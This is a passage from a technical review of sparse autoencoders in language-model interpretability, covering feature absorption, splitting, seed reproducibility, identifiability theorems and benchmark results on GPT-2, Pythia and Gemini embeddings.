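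Only the ban on negative coefficients can prevent this saving. Where feature j is on and feature d is off, z_d − cz_j would be negative. Adding a constant to z_d everywhere fixes that, and b can absorb the constant, but the penalty then rises on every data point. The pair is therefore stable only if

max{z_j : z_d = 0} ≥ (1 − cos θ_dj) × (average of z_j).

Dorrell's full condition treats all the features together. Let u_j be z_j divided by its average, minus one. Then for every feature d,

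−(cos θ_d1, …, cos θ_dm) ∈ convex hull{(u₁, …, u_m) : z_d = 0}.

Each data point where feature d is off has a vector of rescaled coefficients. Some weighted average of these vectors must equal the vector of cosines between atom d and every atom, with the signs reversed.

Suppose that feature j turns on only while feature d is active. The maximum in the pair condition is then zero, so the condition fails unless the two atoms are identical. An optimal dictionary therefore has no feature that turns on only while another is active, so it cannot contain both "elephant" and "animal". As we saw earlier, sparsity alone leaves the elephant direction undetermined. Adding the ℓ1 penalty determines the direction, but the result is a mixture.

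Correlation is much less of a problem. If two features are each on less than half the time, the pair condition holds as long as each sometimes reaches its usual strength while the other is off. Mutually exclusive categories also meet the conditions if their atoms are perpendicular and sometimes no category is active. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so features that meet them may still be wrong.

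### Splitting and absorption

Suppose "dog" and "labrador" have perpendicular unit-length atoms p and q, each active with strength 1. A text about a labrador has the activation p + q, and a text about another dog has the activation p. Coding the labrador text with both atoms gives an ℓ1 penalty of 2, while a single unit-length atom in the direction of p + q gives a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty for texts about other dogs stays at 1, so replacing q with the merged atom lowers the total penalty without adding an atom or any error.

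Training can reach this solution gradually, by tilting the labrador atom towards q + cp:

| Tilt c | Coefficient of "dog" | Coefficient of "labrador" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.03 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The penalty falls at every step, and by the end the dog feature no longer activates on labradors, a pattern called feature absorption. The absorption theorem in the previous section showed only that an encoder can produce this pattern, whereas here the pattern also lowers the loss.

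Feature splitting has the same cause. With more atoms available, each breed can have its own merged atom, and the "dog" atom covers only the remaining breeds. If every breed has its own atom, the broad "dog" feature disappears. Dorrell describes absorption as splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others".

Dorrell cites two real cases. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split in a larger SAE into features for digits, letters and ASCII characters. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that a feature for words starting with S was silent on the word "short". Neither case shows that the network lacks the broad concept, because an optimal dictionary would split or absorb it even if the network stored it separately. (The next section takes up a claim that broad features return in large SAEs.)

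### What an optimal dictionary leaves out

Similarly, a feature missing from the dictionary can remain in the reconstruction error if it varies widely while each dictionary feature is off. "Labrador" does not vary at all while "dog" is off, so if the dictionary contains only "dog", the "dog" atom must tilt towards the labrador direction, even if the two directions were perpendicular in the network. The direction of a broad feature can therefore depend on which narrower features the SAE is too small to include. A larger λ allows the dictionary to leave out more.

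Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), whom Dorrell cites, found SAE features in Gemma 2 that were active on 10% to 50% of data points and came in pairs whose atoms pointed in opposite directions. The pairs disappeared when the SAE allowed negative coefficients.

Dorrell solves the one-dimensional case exactly. Suppose a quantity equals 0, 1 or 2 equally often. One atom requires a bias of 0 and gives an average coefficient of 1, while two opposite atoms with a bias of 1 reduce the average to 2/3. When the sparsity penalty λ is small, the best bias is the median, so one atom is enough only if the quantity is at one end of its range at least half the time. Otherwise two opposite atoms are optimal, and a third would not help. A pair of opposite atoms may therefore represent a single signed quantity in the network.

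### One atom for each ray

Merging features can lower the L1 penalty even when they don't form a hierarchy. Suppose "elephant" and "pink ball" are independent and have perpendicular unit-length atoms. A picture with both has a penalty of 2, but a spare atom for the combination would reduce this to 1.41.

By the triangle inequality, a code that reproduces x exactly has a penalty of at least the distance from b to x. A single atom pointing from b to x achieves this minimum. So with unlimited atoms, each data point activates at most one atom, and data points share an atom only if they lie on the same ray from b. As λ goes to zero, the best b is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. For larger λ, data points within λ of b activate no atom.

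Splitting stops once every ray that needs an atom has one. In a small experiment, Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 neurons on cross-shaped two-dimensional data, and only four neurons stayed active, one for each arm. Real activations are unlikely to lie on so few shared rays, so splitting could continue until almost every data point had its own atom.

The loss also becomes convex, in a suitable reformulation, once there are N(N + 1)/2 atoms for N data points. For 500 million tokens that is about 1.25 × 10¹⁷ atoms, so the limit doesn't describe any real SAE. It does show that even when the data have true sparse features, the true dictionary may not be optimal under an ℓ1 penalty. If the SAE has more atoms than there are true features, it can lower its loss by using the extra atoms for common combinations of features. Many of the recovery theorems avoid this problem by setting the number of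 atoms equal to the number of true features. Dorrell's argument covers the ℓ1 penalty but not TopK.

### Tests on GPT-2

Dorrell tested an ℓ1 SAE with 24,576 neurons, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small using text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. On about 65,000 tokens from the same collection, 3,700 features were active often enough to test. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of these features violated the condition. A partial search through sets of up to 100 features also found no violations.

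No violating pairs appeared on two other English web collections or English Wikipedia, but some did on German and French Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, one feature responds to foreign words in English text. On French Wikipedia, this feature is active so often that it is active whenever a feature for "as" and "like" is. This makes the pair a strict hierarchy there, though not in the SAE's training data.

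Dorrell also applied the SAE to other layers of GPT-2:

| Layer | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating pairs | 146 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

These counts depend on very few features. At layer 6, 18 of the 22 pairs involve the same feature, which is active on every token near the start of a text. At layer 10, the SAE's reconstruction is worse than predicting the average activation, yet only three pairs fail.

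The pair test is also easy to pass, since one data point can be enough. If a feature is active on 1% of tokens with strength 1, and its atom is perpendicular to another feature's atom, the first feature only needs to reach 0.01 once while the other is off. Failing the test is therefore informative, but passing it is weak evidence that an SAE has reached an optimum.

The condition on reconstruction errors gave a similar result. The SAE met it on ordinary text in all the languages tested. On code, four features missed the limit by 1% to 5%, and an SAE with only 768 neurons missed it by up to a factor of 1.9.

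### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

If SAE features reflect what a network has learned, an untrained network should give worse ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on each trained model and on three random versions of it. The first version had the weights from before training. The second had new random weights, with the mean and variance of each matrix matched to the trained model. The third was the same as the second but kept the trained token embeddings. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, so that no word had a consistent representation.

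A language model wrote a description of what activates each of 100 neurons per SAE, then used it to judge whether highlighted tokens in a text had activated that neuron. The scores for the random networks were close to those for the trained ones, especially in larger models, while the control scored near chance. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much data gave similar results.

The features differed in a way that the average score does not show. In the random networks, a typical neuron at every depth responded to one or a few tokens, such as "small" or "tasks". In the trained networks, neurons in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, and some of these neurons still had accurate descriptions.

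Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve sparse structure that is already in language. Multiplying the data by a random matrix changes the dictionary but not the sparse codes, as in the earlier case of two models with equal predictions. An SAE that finds a feature for "small" in a random network may therefore have recovered something real about the text. The experiment shows that a feature can be easy to describe even if the network didn't learn it, but not that SAEs invent features. Heap and colleagues also found that a small random network made even Gaussian data look sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

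Earlier comparisons were more favourable to SAEs. Bricken and colleagues found that description scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that their smallest models also showed a gap between trained and random versions, and that useful chess concepts, unlike words, need not be sparse in the input.

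According to a second-hand account in a comment on the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accept the result but attribute part of it to the automated descriptions. One of Heap and colleagues' own checks supports this explanation. On a model with a billion parameters, SAEs with only four active neurons and far fewer neurons in total reconstructed the activations much worse, but their description scores were about the same.

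### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. They used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 neurons and 500 million tokens, and repeated the tests on another layer and on Llama-3-8B. One baseline had random atoms that never changed, so only the encoder and biases could learn. Another had a fixed random encoder. In the third, "soft-frozen" baseline, each atom could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. They summarise the results like this:

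| Measure | Trained SAE | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting concepts from single neurons or a few | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These baselines are only partly random. An atom that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting direction, so the soft-frozen SAE can learn a good deal. With fixed atoms, the encoder can still learn when each neuron should be active. Ordinary SAEs may therefore be learning from the data too, but the near-ties show that an SAE can score well on these measures without being free to learn both its atoms and its activation patterns.

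The measures may also miss a real difference. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited the standard set of SAE benchmarks and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures. The others were also noisy across repeated runs and did not reliably distinguish better SAEs from worse ones.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested recovery directly, on synthetic data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, which applies the limit on active neurons to a whole batch, recovered three features. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and three other designs recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so reconstruction quality did not show which had recovered more features.

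In the previous section's benchmark, by contrast, the batch version did almost as well as TopK. The synthetic data here are much more crowded. Interference at an inactive neuron is typically about √(20/100), or 0.45, more than six times as much as with 4,096 dimensions. TopK's near-perfect score shows that the task was possible, but the other designs' failures may not carry over to real layers.

Defenders of SAEs also point to practical uses. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering a model's output, and cites evidence that SAE features are more specific to one concept than single neurons are. But successful steering doesn't show that a direction is one of the network's own features, since a merged "dog and labrador" atom could also steer the output.

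### Features that are circles

A network's features may not be single directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift separates it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might form a reducible feature because they could vary independently, whereas the days of the week, arranged in a circle, are irreducible.

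Engels and colleagues searched for such features by grouping SAE atoms with high cosine similarity and examining what each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in a circle in the right order. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B. Their measure of irreducibility ranked the three GPT-2 groups 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000.

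To test whether models use the circles, the researchers asked them questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. GPT-2 answered only 8 of the 49 correctly despite having the circle, so finding a circle doesn't show that the model can calculate with it.

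The plane that the SAE found in layer 8 of Mistral worked nearly as well for these interventions as one fitted using the correct days. The SAE's plane still worked at layer 6, where the fitted plane from layer 8 had almost no effect. This is good evidence that an SAE can find structure the network uses, though the structure is a plane rather than a single atom.

Dorrell's argument about rays suggests that seven atoms are enough for an SAE to represent seven separate days on a circle, because the days lie on seven rays. But in Mistral, "very early on Monday" lies nearer to Sunday, so points also occur between the days. With seven evenly spaced atoms, the sparsity penalty for a point halfway between two atoms is 1.11 times the penalty for a point on an atom. With 14 atoms, it is 1.03 times. Adding atoms keeps lowering the penalty, so a larger SAE can split the circle into ever narrower features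 that have no counterpart in the network.

It is unclear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few others they could interpret. They suggest that most may have more than two dimensions, that their grouping method may miss some, or that few may exist.

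## Do the same features return across runs, dictionary sizes and data sets?

Since a language model's true features are unknown, the main test of an SAE is to retrain it and compare the results. A poor match between two runs doesn't necessarily mean that either found false features. If the network has more features than the SAE has atoms, each run can find a different, incomplete set of true features.

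### Two seeds, two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They paired features across SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once using the decoder atoms and once using the encoder rows. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing. They found that 42% of features were shared for Pythia-160M with 32,768 atoms, and 30% for Llama 3 8B with about 131,000 atoms.

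Most features had either a close match or a poor one. Adding more runs did not help much. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no match in any of the other eight runs. If every feature had the same 42% chance of returning in each run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So some features return in nearly every run, while others almost never do.

Some of the unmatched features are interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to something else.

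Other results looked more favourable. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust to the seed at three layers, based on two seeds. Nelson and colleagues describe two more results in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. Song and colleagues (2025) argued, based on the cosine similarity of matched atoms, that TopK SAEs are stable. Fel and colleagues (2025) made dictionaries more stable by constraining each atom to be a weighted average of data points, which keeps it inside the convex hull of the data.

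### Why the reported figures differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how matches are measured. The average cosine can be high even when many atoms have no close match. For example, if 70% of atoms have partners with a cosine of 0.98 and the rest have partners with a cosine of 0.41, the average is 0.81. Requiring the encoder rows to match as well makes the test stricter. Pairing atoms one-to-one gives nearly the same result as taking each atom's nearest neighbour.

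The rest of the variation in overlap comes from how the SAEs are built and trained. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell when they added atoms or allowed more of them to be active, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an ℓ1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier GPT-2 studies that found over 90% overlap used smaller ReLU SAEs.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature returned in about 75% of the other runs. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) retrained SAEs of three sizes on text embeddings from a Gemini model.

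| Study | Data | Atoms | Measure | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | encoder and decoder cosines of at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | encoder and decoder cosines of at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 32,768 | decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 54.5% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 75% |
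| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 4,096 | decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 87% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 512 | decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 92% |
| Nelson and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 4,096 | average decoder cosine | 0.81 |

The three Gemini rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ mainly in dictionary size, though the largest SAE also has 64 active atoms instead of 32. Small dictionaries are fairly reproducible, and large ones are much less so. This is a problem for anyone who wants a complete list of a model's features, because that would need a very large dictionary.

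### Unstable atoms in a stable subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues had enough runs to estimate how often each feature returns. They called a feature stable if it returned in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it returned in at most 5%. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features. They also tended to respond to the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

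Deleting a set of stable features from the reconstruction also reduced its accuracy and worsened GPT-2's predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones.

One explanation for instability is that several features share a region of activation space with no preferred axes. We saw that two Gaussian sources can rotate within their plane without changing the data. Different runs could therefore learn different atoms in the same plane, just as they could learn atoms at different points around the circle of weekdays. In a synthetic test where the true features occupied few dimensions, SAEs recovered the features' subspace but not the individual features.

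Evidence from GPT-2 suggests that unstable atoms from different runs lie in similar subspaces. A classifier trained to recognise unstable atoms in one SAE did almost as well on the atoms of another. The main directions of one run's unstable atoms also accounted for another run's unstable atoms nearly as well as for its own. But these subspaces are large, with an effective dimension of 59% to 65% of the whole space, compared with about 80% for stable atoms. Any two subspaces of that size overlap a great deal, so their agreement between runs narrows down a feature's direction very little.

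Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled atoms from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built new SAEs from the atoms that recurred most often. After brief training, these SAEs explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones. Using more compute can therefore produce a larger number of reproducible features, though training the new SAEs further made some of the selected atoms drift back towards less stable directions.

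### The same atoms, different codes

Two identical dictionaries can still give different codes, even if all coefficients must be nonnegative. For example, a dictionary could have four atoms in a plane, (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5, with two allowed to be active. The data point (1, 1) is the sum of the first two atoms and also about 0.75 times the sum of the last two. Two encoders could use different pairs for every data point and still reconstruct the data equally well.

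Nelson and colleagues turn this example into a theorem, which shows that at least one dictionary has this defect. The dictionary in their proof is extreme because all its atoms lie in a space of only k dimensions. The theorem also allows the second encoder to be any continuous function, including ones an SAE can't compute. It therefore proves that a stable dictionary isn't enough in general, but it doesn't prove their abstract's claim that SAEs are highly unstable.

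Their positive result uses a weaker form of the restricted isometry property. The full property protects codes from this ambiguity, but checking it for every possible support is infeasible. The approximate version draws two data points at random and requires the property, with its constant δ, only for codes whose active atoms are each active in at least one of those points. Supports that never occur therefore don't matter, but the guarantee covers only the distribution of data used to check the condition.

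If two SAEs both meet this condition with δ < 1, their dictionaries and codes nearly agree, up to order and sign, under three further assumptions. For every atom, two observed supports must share only that atom. The coefficients on each support must vary in all k directions, and both SAEs must reconstruct every data point accurately enough. Like the classical uniqueness proofs, the proof shows that both SAEs use nearly the same subspace for a given support, then intersects subspaces to isolate atoms. While checking it with the proof assistant Lean, Nelson and colleagues found their original assumption about the coefficients too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

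The theorem makes assumptions only about the SAEs' own codes and doesn't refer to true features. This makes the theorem easier to apply, but two SAEs could meet its conditions and agree perfectly even if both absorb "animal" into narrower features.

The "accurately enough" condition is also extremely strict. For k = 40, the bound in the formal statement requires the error on every data point to be less than 10⁻³³ times the length of the largest data point. No trained SAE comes close to this, so the theorem explains why these conditions should help but guarantees nothing about the SAEs in the experiments.

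To estimate how well the isometry condition holds, Nelson and colleagues add up each atom's squared cosines with the other atoms in S and average the totals. For 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the expected value is about 0.10. A TopK SAE on Pythia-160M scored 0.183, and a version trained with a penalty on this quantity scored 0.114, so the penalty removed most of the overlap above the random level. However, the average can be low even when a few supports are badly conditioned, and the theorem depends on the worst support.

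### Success on synthetic data, not on Pythia

Their identifiable SAE changes the TopK design in three ways. It keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values, so coefficients can be negative; it adds the penalty on overlap; and, in the full model, it encodes in five steps instead of one. They trained each version several times on synthetic data with 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, and on activations from Pythia-160M, again with 4,096 atoms. Below, "Atoms" is the average cosine between matched atoms from two runs, and "Supports" is the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

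| Version | Synthetic: atoms | Synthetic: supports | Pythia: atoms | Pythia: supports | Pythia: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| Full model, five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

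The comparison in the synthetic columns is unfair to TopK. The true coefficients were positive or negative, so a TopK SAE would need two opposite atoms for each true one, or 8,192 in total, but it had only 4,096. Allowing negative coefficients removes the need for opposite pairs, which probably explains most of the increase from 0.606 to 0.935.

The second row illustrates better than the theorem how a stable dictionary can come with unstable codes. The atoms nearly agreed, but agreement on which atoms were active was only 0.487. It rose to 0.914 when Nelson and colleagues applied a classical sparse coding algorithm to the same dictionaries. The one-step encoder caused the instability, and the five-step encoder corrected it.

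On Pythia, the same encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error and the least stable features. An image model, DINOv2, showed the same pattern, with the similarity of atoms falling from 0.836 for TopK to 0.807 for the full model. Nelson and colleagues suspect that different training runs get stuck at different solutions, and add that 4,096 atoms may be too few for the data. Pythia's activations may also have no exact sparse code of this kind, in which case a more flexible encoder would allow more good approximations. The experiments can't separate these explanations, but they show that near-perfect recovery on random synthetic atoms is a poor guide to what happens in a language model.

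The most stable version on Pythia allowed only negative coefficients, but two of its runs still agreed on just 63% of the atoms active in either run.

### Dictionaries smaller than the truth

Classical uniqueness theorems compare dictionaries of the same size, but nobody knows how many features a language model has. Peng and colleagues ask what happens when the chosen size is wrong. They assume that each data point is exactly a nonnegative linear combination of at most K of the M true atoms. Every set of K atoms must occur in the data, with coefficients that vary freely. The true dictionary and those compared with it must also satisfy the lower bound in the restricted isometry property.

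Their first theorem covers rivals that reproduce all the data:

- No rival can use fewer than K active atoms per data point, however large it is.
- A rival with fewer than M atoms must allow at least 2K active ones.
- A rival with M atoms and at most K active ones is the true dictionary in a different order.

Suppose K = 1 and the data lie on three lines in a plane. A dictionary of three atoms can describe every point with one active atom. Two atoms can also describe every point, but points on at least one line need both. The theorem doesn't cover alternative dictionaries with more than M atoms and at least K active, so it doesn't rule out feature splitting in an SAE that is larger than the true dictionary.

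Real SAEs are probably smaller than the truth and reconstruct the data imperfectly. The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, addresses this case. Let p_i be the probability that atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities over all atoms except the m most frequent. Consider a dictionary of size m whose squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible for that size, with at most K atoms active. It recovers atom i, both its direction and when it is active, whenever

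p_i ≥ C·T(m),

where C does not depend on m or M. The theorem assumes that no atom always brings another with it, and that the coefficients spread over their whole range.

The proof compares the learned dictionary with one that simply keeps the m most frequent true atoms. That dictionary's error is at most K·T(m), so the learned dictionary's error can't be much larger. If atom i is common relative to this error, the learned dictionary must accurately reconstruct most of the supports that contain it. To reconstruct a whole support accurately, the learned dictionary must have a matching subspace, and intersecting these subspaces isolates the atom.

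The principle is a reasonable explanation for the results of the seed studies. Any two good dictionaries must share the frequent atoms, but the theorem does not constrain which rare ones they contain. In all three studies that measured frequency, the features that returned were generally more frequent than those that did not. Training may also explain this pattern, because rare features get fewer updates, and longer training increases agreement.

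The theorem's guarantee is very weak. Suppose the atoms' frequencies follow a power law with exponent 2, so the i-th most frequent atom has frequency proportional to 1/i². Then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the condition holds for i up to about the square root of m. With constants set to one, it holds for 64 atoms in a dictionary of 4,096 and 362 in one of 131,072. With an exponent of 1.1, which is closer to that of word frequencies in a language, it holds for about two atoms in a dictionary of 4,096.

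However, the constant in the proof exceeds 10³⁰⁰⁰ for K = 32, so read literally, the theorem doesn't guarantee that any atoms are recovered at any dictionary size that anyone could train. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share in simulations and say that the bound isn't tight. The theorem also assumes a nearly optimal dictionary but doesn't show that training finds one.

### Tests across sizes and data sets

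Peng and colleagues tested the principle on two models that turn a whole text into one vector, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on about 90 million embeddings. They then checked which directions in a small SAE had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger one.

For SAEs with 4,096 atoms, 72.6% of the Gemini directions and 69.4% of the Nemotron directions persisted in all five larger SAEs. That is about 2,970 Gemini directions, compared with the 64 in the calculation above. Matching features by when they were active gave 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron.

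Persistence across dictionary sizes is more impressive when compared with persistence across seeds. At 32,768 atoms, 48.5% of the Gemini directions persisted in both larger SAEs, while only 54.5% matched an SAE of the same size trained with a different seed. Retraining with a new seed therefore loses nearly half of the directions, and changing the size adds little to that loss.

For the test across data sets, they trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on five mixtures of sources, such as only those built from Wikipedia or only the others. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, depending on the pair of mixtures. For principal component analysis, the figure was at most 15% and usually near zero. One mixture contains the other four, so some pairs share training data, which probably raises the upper end of the range. But some of the mismatch must come from the seeds, which would cause some even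 with identical data.

These results fit the theory, but something other than true sparse features could also produce them. Principal components are a weak baseline, because a small change in the data can rotate them. Almost any SAE will also learn an atom for a dense cluster of similar texts. For example, one feature in the largest Gemini SAE is active on copies of a standard sentence about "Percent Daily Values" on food labels. That feature would return in every run, whether or not the embedding model has a feature for the sentence.

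The overlap between the two embedding models is harder to dismiss, since the models were built separately. Peng and colleagues counted features as shared if their activations had a correlation of at least 0.7. By that measure, the models' largest SAEs had about 11,000 features in common, or 8%, including ones for trade tariffs and mechanical bearings. But this agreement could still reflect structure in the text, as with the SAEs on random networks. Peng and colleagues leave the internal layers of language models, where most people use SAEs, to future work.

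### Do broad features come back?

Peng and colleagues predict that larger SAEs replace broad features with narrower ones only temporarily, contrary to the usual view that this continues as SAEs grow. Their third theorem covers families of one parent feature and two children, in which exactly one child is active whenever the parent is, and neither is active otherwise. If a family is frequent enough, a nearly optimal dictionary has one neuron for the parent and one for each child, each active on nearly the same data points as its feature. The children's directions remain uncertain, as in the earlier elephant example.

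Suppose "pet" is the parent of "dog" and "cat". If the SAE has one neuron for the whole family, it learns a mixture that is active on every pet. With two neurons, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and neither covers all pets. With three, it can learn each original feature separately, so a neuron for "pet" returns.

Something similar happened with the feature for words beginning with "a" in the Gemini SAEs. For each two-letter beginning, the table shows the share of words on which that feature was active.

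| Atoms | Active atoms allowed | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The second column is a problem for the prediction. Peng and colleagues allowed more active atoms in the larger SAEs, and the dip disappeared when they allowed 128 in the small ones too. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit on active atoms. That seems right, and if so, the return of the broad feature is not good evidence for an effect of dictionary size.

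They also checked labelled hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. At every level, average recovery was best with 65,536 or 131,072 atoms. No SAE reliably detected a city's continent until the text included a question about which continent the city was in.

Dorrell's argument that the objective forces splitting does not contradict Peng and colleagues' result, because the two concern different objectives. Under an ℓ1 penalty, merging "dog" with "labrador" lowers the loss even when there are plenty of atoms, so a larger dictionary gives no reason for the broad feature to return. Peng and colleagues use no such penalty and only limit the number of active atoms to exactly the true number, so merging does not lower the loss.

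Merging two features into one atom can harm the reconstruction, depending on their coefficients. If "dog" and "labrador" always have equal strength, a merged atom can replace both. If "labrador" is sometimes stronger, using the merged atom for all of the labrador part adds too much "dog", and removing the excess would take a negative coefficient. The theorem assumes that such cases are common, which rules out this kind of absorption. Nobody has checked whether they are common among real features.

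The observations are also compatible. Dorrell found no strict hierarchies in an ℓ1 SAE on GPT-2, while Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent–child pairs in their largest Gemini SAE, including "Music", "Jazz" and "John Coltrane". Dorrell's condition rules out a pair only if the child is never active without its parent, whereas Peng and colleagues require the parent to be active on roughly 70% or more of the child's data points. Many of their pairs could therefore satisfy Dorrell's condition even though a person would call them hierarchies. This evidence suggests that an ℓ1 penalty or too low a limit on active atoms can make an SAE lose a broad feature, and that adding atoms is not enough to recover it.
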